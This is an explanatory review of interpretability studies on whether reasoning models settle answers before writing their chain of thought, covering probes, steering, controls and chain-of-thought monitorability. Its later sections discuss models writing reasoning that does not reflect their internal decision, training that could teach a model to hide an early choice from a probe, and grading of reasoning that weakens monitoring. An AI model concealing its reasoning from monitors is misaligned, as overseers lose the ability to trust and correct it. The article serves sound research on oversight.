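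For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-mention probe was 96.6% accurate against a baseline of 23.4%. The final-answer probe was 22.1% accurate against a baseline of 18.6%. This gives:

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the two accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%, with a gap of 0.575. On a public set of logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B had accuracies of 70.5% and 16.6%. The puzzle test is weaker because only 61 traces named a wrong candidate before the right one, so the experimenters had to use positions where the right answer might already be in the text.

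The final-answer probe beat guessing on the synthetic puzzles by 1.7 standard errors, short of the demanding threshold of 3 that Han and colleagues had set in advance. With a larger set of 883 traces, some of which already contained the right answer, the probe reached 23.2% against a baseline of 18.7% and passed the threshold. So there may be a faint signal of the final answer at these positions, much weaker than the signal for the next word.

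These readings came from the last layer, but the pattern was the same from layer 20 of 32 upwards. The next-mention probe was more than 90% accurate in those layers, while the final-answer probe stayed at about 20%. At layer 16, neither probe worked. The lower layers were worth checking because the last layer has to predict the next token, so the next word might have dominated only there.

Han and colleagues also measured how well a probe could read the final answer near the place where the model's conclusion first states it:

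| Position | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

The peak of 85.7% mostly reflects what the model is about to write. A decision should persist, but in the last row the reading falls by more than half as soon as the model has written the answer. The earlier rows alone would be consistent with a decision forming over the final few words. The model may still have the answer stored at an earlier token, where a probe on a single token can't find it, but that wouldn't change what the peak mostly reflects.

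### A case where the final answer dominates

The same study includes a counterexample. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on, using questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam. This time they used an attention probe over the whole prefix, like the one that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They took readings wherever the model would refer, within the next 64 tokens, to an option letter other than its final answer. The baseline always guessed the most common letter.

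At layer 22, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0 percentage points and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8, over 467 questions. Layer 31 gave nearly the same difference. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing, which makes the next letter a harder target. But several checks suggest that the final-answer reading is real:

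- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. It was following the model's choice, not the facts.
- Before the text had referred to any option letter, the probe was already 40.2 points above its baseline.
- Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

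The two results cannot yet be reconciled because they differ in model, task, thinking mode, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing both Qwen models on both sets of questions with the attention probe. On the synthetic puzzles, the next-mention probes did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training error. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher error than it started with. Han and colleagues therefore computed no accuracies for the puzzles.

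The remaining case was Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, where the final answer was again easier to read, by 35.6 points at layer 19. This result is exploratory because the researchers wrote its rules after one of the training checks had failed. If it holds up, the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-4B would show both patterns.

The probe design seems a likely cause. The puzzle experiment used a single-token probe, and in DeepSeek-R1 a single-token probe also missed answers that an attention probe could read. At the token before a name, the activations may mostly encode that name. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the puzzles may also differ because the model hasn't yet worked out the answer when it mentions the first candidate.

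### Controls for a probe

Most of the controls in the puzzle experiment are cheap, and any study of this kind could use them.

| Control | What it tests | Result for Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels in training | Whether the probe scores well with nothing to learn | 14.4%, below guessing |
| Read a random position in the same trace | Whether the signal belongs to this position | 20.4%, near guessing |
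| Plant the answer in the activations | Whether the probe would notice an answer if one were there | 97.5% at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth |
| Try larger probes | Whether the probe is too small, or only memorises | Training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, test accuracy stayed below 20% |
| Read where the answer has to be present | Whether the method works at all | 85.7% just before the model writes its answer |
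| Check that training error fell | Whether the probe learned anything | Failed for most next-mention attention probes |

Training a probe on shuffled labels should reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the baseline is wrong. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering lettered questions, a probe trained on shuffled next-option labels still scored 42.6%, while guessing among three options would give 33.3%. Models tend to discuss the options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others, and a probe can learn this without any information about the particular question. Han and colleagues did not count that model's results as evidence, although they were in the same direction as the puzzle results.

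Planted signals are most useful when a probe finds nothing, because they test how weak a signal it can detect. The experimenter adds a representation of the right candidate to each activation, at a known strength, and trains the probe again. On the puzzles, the probe scored 24.9% with about a thirtieth of the full strength, compared with 22.1% with nothing added. A natural signal in the same form would have to be very weak for the probe to miss it, but this control can't rule out that the network represents its final answer in a different form. On the public logic puzzles, the probe couldn't detect even a tenth of the full strength, so its failure to find the final answer there is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

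Researchers can also use this control to decide whether to look at the real data. Han and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-4B's activations already contained the answer to an MMLU question before any reasoning. In their first attempt, the probe failed to find a planted answer, so they discarded the attempt as uninformative. They changed how the probe represented the options and confirmed that it could find an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time. Only then did they look at the natural activations, where the probe scored 26.6%, against 25% for guessing.

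The test of larger probes used only activations from before the reasoning started, so it doesn't show whether a larger probe would have found the final answer at the positions just before a wrong candidate's name.

A probe that fails to train shows nothing about the activations, but it can have the same accuracy as a properly trained probe that finds no information. If Boppana and colleagues had tried only their lowest learning rate, they could have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 had no early answer. Studies should report training error along with test accuracy, especially when they claim that something is absent.

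### Why a readable answer may not be a cause

A probe can pass all of these controls and still read information that the model never uses. For example, in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the first few tokens, how long a model's reasoning would be. The probes predicted well on a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The model counts through the digits one by one, so a longer question leads to longer reasoning, and the probes needed only the length of the question, not evidence of a plan. They predicted poorly on a task about paths through a graph, where the length of the question gives no such clue.

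Steering directly tests whether the direction that the probe found affects the model's answer. The experimenter changes the activations along that direction and observes whether the answer changes. Any large enough change can disrupt a network, so the experimenter also needs to make a change of the same size in an unrelated direction and compare the results.

### Steering yes/no answers

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used this method on five instruction-following models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four types of yes/no questions: whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether a historical sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

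The probe is the difference between two averages. At the last token before the reasoning, Cox and colleagues averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = mean activation before "yes" − mean activation before "no"

A new activation is read as indicating "yes" if it points in a similar direction to w. This similarity predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The other six included all five logical deduction results, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on that task, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the models probably worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

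The objection about the next word has little force here, because the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:" and the next word is therefore the start of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also shuffled which letter stood for "yes", so the probe can't have learned a letter. It could still have learned features of the question that make one answer likely, such as an iPhone in a sentence about the Second World War.

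To steer, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers took questions that each model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. As a baseline, they pushed by the same amount in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the baseline in every case. The gap was especially wide in the two largest models, where random directions had less effect.

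According to the abstract of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference version by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, steering flipped answers "in over 50% of cases". That figure means little on its own, because a model that can no longer reason and guesses at random will change half of its yes/no answers. The flip rate under strong pushes in random directions did level off at about 50%. The evidence comes from comparing the effect of the steering direction with that of random directions.

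An answer that exists before the reasoning may not be final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers on anachronisms changed in every model. On that task, the models often followed misleading text even though they didn't need the text to answer.

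### What steered models write

Cox and colleagues also examined how the reasoning changed when steering produced a wrong answer. They expected two faults. In confabulation, the model makes up a false premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted a sentence about him as plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

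They argue that steering can't simply have damaged the model when it confabulates, because selecting a falsehood that fits takes intact reasoning. They also argue that in cases of non-entailment, the answer changes without any change in the written reasoning that would justify it, so steering must affect the answer at least partly without going through the written reasoning.

The labels in Cox and colleagues' study don't rule out that steering damaged the model's reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classify the traces, then classify a random sample of 200 again. In the first round, it labelled 108 of these 200 as hallucination, which combines a false premise with a conclusion that doesn't follow. It labelled another 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger, so results at low strengths are more informative.

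A larger problem is that the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer. Non-entailment could mean that steering towards "no" took effect only when the model came to write its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether they changed an early decision or only the last step. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase, which would help to distinguish the two. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that the direction exists before the reasoning and that it influences answers, but not that the model uses it that early.

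Steering also failed on the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A probe could predict the model's answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the same direction changed hardly any more answers than steering along a random one. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Alternatively, the steering method may not suit this model, which uses a mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only some parts of the network. Another group left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

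### Steering the choice to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They asked whether the models decide to use a tool, such as a weather service, before reasoning about it. Each prompt contains a request and a list of available tools, and the model either calls a tool or does not.

A linear probe predicted this choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The high starting value may not reflect a decision, because the prompt often makes the right choice obvious. Some prompts on one benchmark may offer no tools at all, and a probe could predict those cases just by detecting the empty tool list.

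Steering used the same difference of averages as in Cox and colleagues' study. These are the shares of choices that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 test examples for each figure:

| Model | Benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

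The abstract gives a range of 7–79%, whose lower end does not match these figures. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true/false task, and it changed no choices. This is a much clearer result than in the yes/no experiments, where random directions changed up to half of the answers. A single unrelated direction is a less demanding control than many random ones, but the contrast suggests that the effect is specific to tool use.

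When steering changed the model's choice, the reasoning often justified the new one. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool could set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning still mentioned the mismatch but treated the volume tool as if it could play the song, and the model set the volume to 100. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently sorted such changes in reasoning into categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions that justified the call.

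Steering against a tool call usually had a different effect. On When2Call, there were 27 such cases where Qwen3-4B changed its choice and the judges agreed, and in 18 of them the main effect was longer, more hesitant reasoning. In one trace, the reasoning dwelt on whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, and the model then asked the user for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues see this as evidence that the choice comes before the reasoning. But they also applied the steering throughout the response, so it could act on both the text and the final choice. One of their results suggests that it acts partly through the text. With thinking turned off, the strongest steering towards a tool changed 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices on When2Call, compared with 62% with thinking on. If steering only replaced a decision the model had already made, it would not be obvious why reasoning doubled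 its effect. With more reasoning, steering acts on more tokens, and each sentence it distorts becomes input for the next.

### Removing the answer's direction

Li and colleagues took a related approach to check their logit-lens readings. They identified the direction in the activations that raises the score of the correct answer's token, and reduced the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

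Here d is the answer's direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α = 1 completely removes the component along d. If the answer depends on that component, some correct answers should become wrong, or some wrong answers correct. The share of answers that changed in this way reached 23% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On a planning task, it reached 38% for the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 55% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

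These figures are closer to upper limits than to typical effects. Li and colleagues tried strengths (α) of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, which they acknowledge may overstate the effect. The formula leaves (1 − α) times the original component, so a strength of 1 removes it, while higher strengths reverse it and push the model away from the answer. At α = 10, the reversed component is nine times its original size. The 55% also represents only 11 changed answers out of 20 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

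The choice of direction also limits the conclusion. The direction comes from the model's own output layer, where it determines how likely the answer's token is. Pushing against it near the top of the network will make the model less likely to write that token, whether or not the model had decided anything earlier. The strongest effect did come from late layers. So the experiment supports the modest claim that the logit lens reads something the model uses to write its answer, but provides little evidence about when the model chose that answer.

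### Swapping one state for another

Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from their own steering attempt because it failed a planned check. They pushed Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate at the point where it gives its answer, which is where an effect should have been easiest to produce. None of 400 answers changed, so the method couldn't have detected an effect even there.

They then swapped whole activations within a trace. At layer 20, they replaced the activation just before the model named candidate B with the one from just before it named another candidate, C. The model then named C in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the trace. When the replacement came from another mention of B, the model still named B 98.2% of the time, so the swap itself caused little disruption.

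The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. The swap can therefore change which candidate the model mentions next while almost always leaving its answer unchanged. This fits the probe results on the same puzzles, where the activation at this position carried information about the next name but very little about the answer.

The final answer may still depend on such states, because the swap affected only one layer at one token, and the model could still draw on the puzzle and everything else it had written. Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. They also point out that the swap was almost certain to change the next word, since the activation just before a word has to contain what the later layers need to write it.

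### How early the answer exists

Researchers disagree about what these results imply about reasoning in general. Wang argues in a position paper that reasoning takes place mainly in the hidden states and that the written text is not the reasoning itself. Internal answers that can be read early, such as those on Boppana and colleagues' easy questions, fit this view well, because the text can't have produced an answer that was present before the text began.

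Xu and colleagues found something different on tasks that need many steps. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks, across 12 sets of questions. Their probe, much like the tuned lens, passes an activation through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. Unlike the tuned lens, it learns to predict the final answer instead of the next token.

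On the counting task, the answer is "even" or "odd", so guessing is right half the time. After the second-to-last digit had been counted, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic horizon", by which they mean that the models mostly prepare the next step and don't have a precise result in advance.

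On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes did find the answer early, though less reliably. Xu and colleagues call this a rough impression of the answer, because on almost every task the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly without reasoning. That comparison somewhat disadvantages the early activations, because a model answering directly is prompted for the answer and uses all its layers to produce it, whereas an activation at the start of a trace mainly serves to begin the reasoning. The probe may also miss some of the information in the activations.

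The early signal is useful for deciding when a model can skip its reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B do so whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions, but on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

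Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, since recalling a fact takes far fewer steps than counting a long list of digits. The counting task is also an extreme case because a single uncounted digit can reverse the answer, so the probe could stay at 50% while the model makes steady progress. The model also states its answer soon after counting the last digit, so a late jump in the probe could mean that the model has just worked out the answer or that it is about to write it. The two-target test addresses this ambiguity.

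Finding that the answer becomes readable late doesn't refute Wang's view either. A model could do each step of the count in its hidden states and use the text only to store the results. The answer would then appear late even though all the computation was internal. A probe shows only when an answer becomes readable, so to decide between these accounts, experimenters would have to change the written steps and the hidden states separately and compare the effects on the answer.

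### When a reading becomes a training signal

Esakkiraja and colleagues propose penalizing a model during training whenever a probe can confidently predict its choice before the reasoning begins. They hope the reasoning would then determine the choice, but they have not yet tested this.

A model could reduce such a penalty either by deciding later or by deciding just as early but representing the choice in a form the probe can't read. The probe's confidence would fall in both cases, so it could no longer show which had happened. The same problem arises if developers use a probe to select the traces they train a model on, because training then favours any behaviour the probe doesn't flag.

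Any check on the result therefore has to use something the training did not. A new probe trained on the trained model's activations would be a start, although a probe of the same design might miss the same things. A better test would be to make the model answer before it does any reasoning. If it still makes the same choices as it did before training, but the original probe can no longer read them, the training has probably hidden the early choice from the probe without removing it. An experimenter could also put an error in the reasoning and see whether the trained model follows it more often than the original did.

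## From small open models to deployed ones

Most of the experiments so far used open-weight models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, but most people use closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private. The phenomenon (a model still writing deliberation after its answer has settled) and the methods for detecting it have a reasonable chance of carrying over to closed models. Any particular trained probe has almost no chance of carrying over, and the measured numbers already vary widely among open models.

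The phenomenon has appeared in several model families. Scalena and colleagues found long stretches of text after the commitment boundary in models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, and Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. Open and closed models can also behave alike. People first saw the wrong car-wash answer in a closed Claude model, and Jo then reproduced it in Qwen3-8B. But two models can make the same mistake for different internal reasons.

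A trained probe works only on the model it was trained on. A linear probe has one weight per option for every number in an activation. DeepSeek-R1's activations have 7,168 numbers per token at each layer, Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096 and Qwen3.5-4B's have 2,560, so a probe for one of these models can't take the others' activations as input. Equal lengths would not be enough, because separately trained networks may not store the same information in the same positions. A fine-tuned copy of a model may stay similar enough for the original's probe to work, but an experimenter would have to check.

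The methods carry over with some adjustment. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon adapted Boppana and colleagues' attention probe to Qwen3-8B and changed it to ignore the first token of the prompt. Without this change, some of the probes at one layer failed. They abandoned a run on Llama-3.1-8B before training a probe, because the labels came from the next letter in the text and only reflected the order of the options. The model went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter.

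The logit lens needs no training, so it is easier to apply to another model. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on Gemma 3 12B, which was not among their nine main models, and found that confabulated steps made up 58.1% of the mismatches, compared with 58.0% for the main models. The close match is partly luck, because the share in individual models ranged from 37.4% to 75.4%.

### The same model on new questions

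A probe can lose accuracy on new questions even when the model stays the same. The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU-Redux were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, though still well above guessing.

The best layer may have changed, though. Boppana and colleagues report results from the best-performing layer, and their analysis of second thoughts in DeepSeek-R1 uses layer 32 for MMLU-Redux and layer 52 for GPQA-Diamond. Keeping layer 32 for the new questions might have lowered the score. An experimenter could find out which layer works by running some complete traces on the new questions, since the model's final answers supply the labels.

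Scalena and colleagues trained their stage probe on MATH-500 and tested it on AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. The ranges below cover those three test sets.

| Model | Detected on MATH-500 | Detected on new sets | Fired too early on new sets | Median delay on new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 69–97% | 3–20% | 3–23% of the trace |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 78–98% | 0–21% | 5–47% of the trace |
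| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62% | 98–99% | 0% | 25–36% of the trace |

Gemma's probe did better on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which is suspicious. One likely reason is that Gemma often reaches its boundary early in the trace, which leaves the probe more time to fire, and the detection rate seems to count late firings. The long delays fit this explanation. The detection rates therefore show that the probe eventually detects a settled answer, but not that it locates the boundary precisely.

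A comparison with fixed cuts is more convincing. Scalena and colleagues also stopped each trace at a set percentage of its length, between 50% and 95%. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b was right 80% of the time with its full reasoning, and fixed cuts lowered this to as little as 57%. The probe kept more accuracy at every comparable reduction in length, and it also did better than fixed cuts on the three new sets, so it must detect something about individual traces. The fixed cuts had an advantage, because they require knowing in advance how long each trace will be.

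The savings varied a lot between tasks. With gpt-oss-20b, the probe saved 35% of the reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME 2025, but only 6% on ZebraLogic. All of these questions have a single answer that a program can check. Scalena and colleagues did not test code, open-ended questions or other languages.

### Larger models

Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four smaller models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smaller models are distillations, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. All five answered MMLU-Redux questions. The researchers left out GPQA-Diamond because it was so hard for the small models that they chose mostly the same few answer letters.

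The larger the model, the better a probe could predict its final answer at the start of the reasoning. For the 671B model, the probe reached high accuracy quickly and then levelled off. For the models from 7B to 32B, accuracy stayed flat for much of the reasoning and rose late. For the 1.5B model, accuracy started near chance and climbed steeply in the second half. Boppana and colleagues attribute this pattern to larger models storing more facts in their parameters, since MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge.

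This suggests that a still larger model would also hold its answer early on such questions, but the evidence is weaker than a trend over five sizes would normally provide. The 7B, 14B and 32B models performed much the same, despite a more than fourfold difference in size. The big change comes between 32B and 671B, but those models also differ in architecture and training. DeepSeek trained R1, the 671B model, with reinforcement learning, and trained the smaller distilled models to imitate its text. Any of these differences could contribute to the earlier answer.

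The gap between the probe and the text monitor was smaller in the small models, especially during the first half of the trace, so their text was a better guide to their internal answer state. In the 671B model, R1, the gap was larger at the beginning but closed faster.

If stored knowledge explains the trend, the amount of performative reasoning depends on how hard a question is for the particular model. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) might answer an exam question at once but still need its written reasoning for a research problem. Because people give more capable models harder work, a larger model won't necessarily show more performative reasoning in everyday use.

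### A failed reproduction

Han and colleagues tried and failed to find early answers in the 7B distillation. They followed Boppana and colleagues' approach: they used MMLU-Redux questions, took the model's own final answer letter as the label, and kept both right and wrong answers. The model finished 670 of 1,000 questions within the 4,096-token limit. On GPQA-Diamond it finished only 15 of 198, too few to analyse.

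A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common letter would have given 26.7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. By the end, the probe's accuracy had risen to 91.5%.

The weaker probe is one plausible cause. It pooled over 64 tokens instead of the whole prefix, so it would miss an answer the model had stored before that window. The shuffled-label control that failed for this model concerned the next option, not the early reading of the final answer. The unfinished traces are a less likely cause, because the questions the model could finish in time were probably the easier ones, where an early answer should be easier to find.

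Size alone doesn't explain the failure either. Han and colleagues later used a probe over the whole prefix on Qwen3-8B, which is about as large, and found early answers. On the 242 questions with readings both before and after the text first mentioned the final letter, the probe was 73.1% accurate before that mention and 90.0% accurate after it. They also tried such a probe on the 7B distillation, but a control failed again and they computed no results. It is still unknown whether that model holds its answers early. Boppana and colleagues' curve for it is flat at first and rises late, which suggests that any early signal is much weaker than in the 671B model.

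### What reasoning training changes

Deployed reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models in training as well as size. To isolate the effect of training, Li and colleagues compared three R1 distillations with Qwen2.5 models of the same size. In the table below, "Agreement" is their Belief-CoT Agreement, and the last two columns give confabulated steps as a share of all detected mismatches.

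| Size | Agreement, Qwen2.5 | Agreement, distilled | Confabulated, Qwen2.5 | Confabulated, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% | – | – |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% | 57.6% | 37.4% |

Average agreement hardly changed at 7B, rose at 14B and fell at 32B. These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. At 14B, agreement rose by 39 percentage points on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects and fell by 22 on a logic puzzle. At 32B, most of the fall comes from the MMLU-Pro question set, where agreement dropped from 89.7% to 23.1%. Without it, the average difference is about 1 point.

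The mix of mismatches changed most at 32B, where confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches and contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes what a monitor needs to detect. A monitor tuned to detect text that continues after the answer has settled might miss the contradictions.

These percentages are shares of the mismatches rather than of all steps, so the share can fall even if the number of confabulated steps doesn't. For example, if 576 of 1,000 mismatches were confabulated steps, adding 540 mismatches of other types would lower the share from 57.6% to 37.4%. MMLU-Pro may account for many of the additional mismatches, and repeating the breakdown without it would show how much of the shift remains.

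The pairs are less closely matched than they seem, because Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, while DeepSeek trained its distilled models from versions without that tuning. The distilled models also learned from another model's traces, whereas the makers of frontier models apply reinforcement learning directly. The comparison supports the view that training can change how closely the written reasoning matches the model's internal state, but we can't use it to predict which way a particular closed model has changed.

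### Difficulty, family or benchmark

The three main studies explain variation differently. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, Scalena and colleagues emphasise model family, and Li and colleagues emphasise the benchmark (the set of questions). Each study also has results that its main explanation doesn't cover.

| Study | What it measures | Main explanation | Result that complicates it |
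|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | How much faster the monitor improves than the probe | Difficulty | On the same hard questions, the rate is 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b |
| Scalena and colleagues | Where in the trace confidence jumps | Model family | For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary falls anywhere from 43% to 68%, depending on the questions |
| Li and colleagues | How often the lens and the text agree | Benchmark | On MMLU-Pro, agreement ranges from 13% to 92%, depending on the model |

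Boppana and colleagues compared two question sets that differ in subject and in the kind of thinking they require, as well as in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the benchmark. To isolate difficulty, an experimenter could sort the questions within one set by how often the model gets them right without reasoning.

The choice of questions explains some of the disagreement about model family. Scalena and colleagues filtered out the easiest questions, and Boppana and colleagues used only two large models, so neither group could test the other's explanation well.

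The measures also reflect different habits. Scalena and colleagues report the boundary as a share of the trace, which depends on how much the model writes after settling on an answer. Suppose two models each settle after 400 tokens, then one writes another 400 and the other another 1,600. Their boundaries fall at 50% and 20%. A family effect could therefore reflect how long each developer's models go on checking. Reporting the number of tokens before and after the boundary would separate checking time from the time taken to settle.

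Li and colleagues' measure is sensitive to the format of the answers, which would make the benchmark a more likely explanation. They found no significant difference between their four primary models (p = 0.45), but this test compares averages over all seven benchmarks, so differences can cancel out if one model does better on planning and another on general knowledge.

These explanations are compatible. How hard a question is for the model probably determines whether the answer is present at the start of its reasoning, and the habits it learned in training probably determine how much text follows. Benchmark results depend on both, and on the quirks of the benchmark's answer format. To test this, researchers would need to run several model families on the same unfiltered questions and apply all three measures to the same traces.

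### Long tasks without a single answer

A model working as an agent takes actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A coding agent might read a file, change a line, run the tests and then change something else. At the start there is no final answer for a probe to find, because the right fix may depend on a test result that doesn't exist yet. Scalena and colleagues did not test such tasks, and they warn that a commitment boundary may not exist in them or may take a different form.

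An experimenter can study each action separately by treating it as the answer and looking for the point before it where the choice settles, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for the decision to use a tool. Forced answering becomes harder because every rerun has to start from the same state of the files and programs. The amount of data also grows. For DeepSeek-R1, storing every layer's activations for one 100,000-token trace would take about 87 gigabytes.

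Even a complete set of such readings might miss a plan that spans many actions. The model could settle each choice just before making it, even if its overall goal was fixed long before. Finding that goal would require a different label, such as which of several objectives the model eventually pursued.

### When training grades the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. If the grader also scores the written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. A model that loses points for mentioning a shortcut could stop using the shortcut, or it could keep using it without saying so.

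In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some of its models during training, though not GPT-5.5's. It found no clear loss of monitorability in its analyses, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading and expects that enough of it would, in principle, make written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

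Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models. This is one person's judgement of evidence that OpenAI supplied, but it broadly supports OpenAI's conclusion.

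A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes accidents at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's. It warns that the effects could spread if a developer starts training the next model on an affected model's reasoning. The post also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority. It praises OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, but OpenAI's own disclosure contradicts this.

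If a model's written reasoning is graded during training, what the grader rewards could affect how long the text takes to state an answer that a probe can already detect. Rewarding concise, direct reasoning could shorten this delay, while rewarding thorough deliberation could lengthen it by encouraging the model to go through alternatives it has already rejected. Results from an open model can't show which of these happened in a closed one, and outsiders usually don't know whether the closed model's reasoning was graded at all.

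### Looping before each token

A standard Transformer sends each token through its layers only once, so long calculations have to pass through the text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

A looped Transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, sends the token through part of the stack several times before producing any text. If a block of b layers out of L runs r times, the number of layer steps per token is:

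steps = L + (r − 1)b

A model with 100 layers that runs a 20-layer block of them four times takes 100 + 3 × 20 = 160 steps. It can compute more before it has to produce text, and that computation exists only as activations.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported that OpenAI used this design in part of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Information, a technology publication, first reported this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information's story as alarmist and said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

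OpenAI's release documents do not confirm the design. Its *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention looping, and the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the architecture. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model design, still treated the design as a rumour on 9 September 2026 and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding the chain of thought. The best evidence is therefore press reporting and a response in which OpenAI staff accept some use of the technique.

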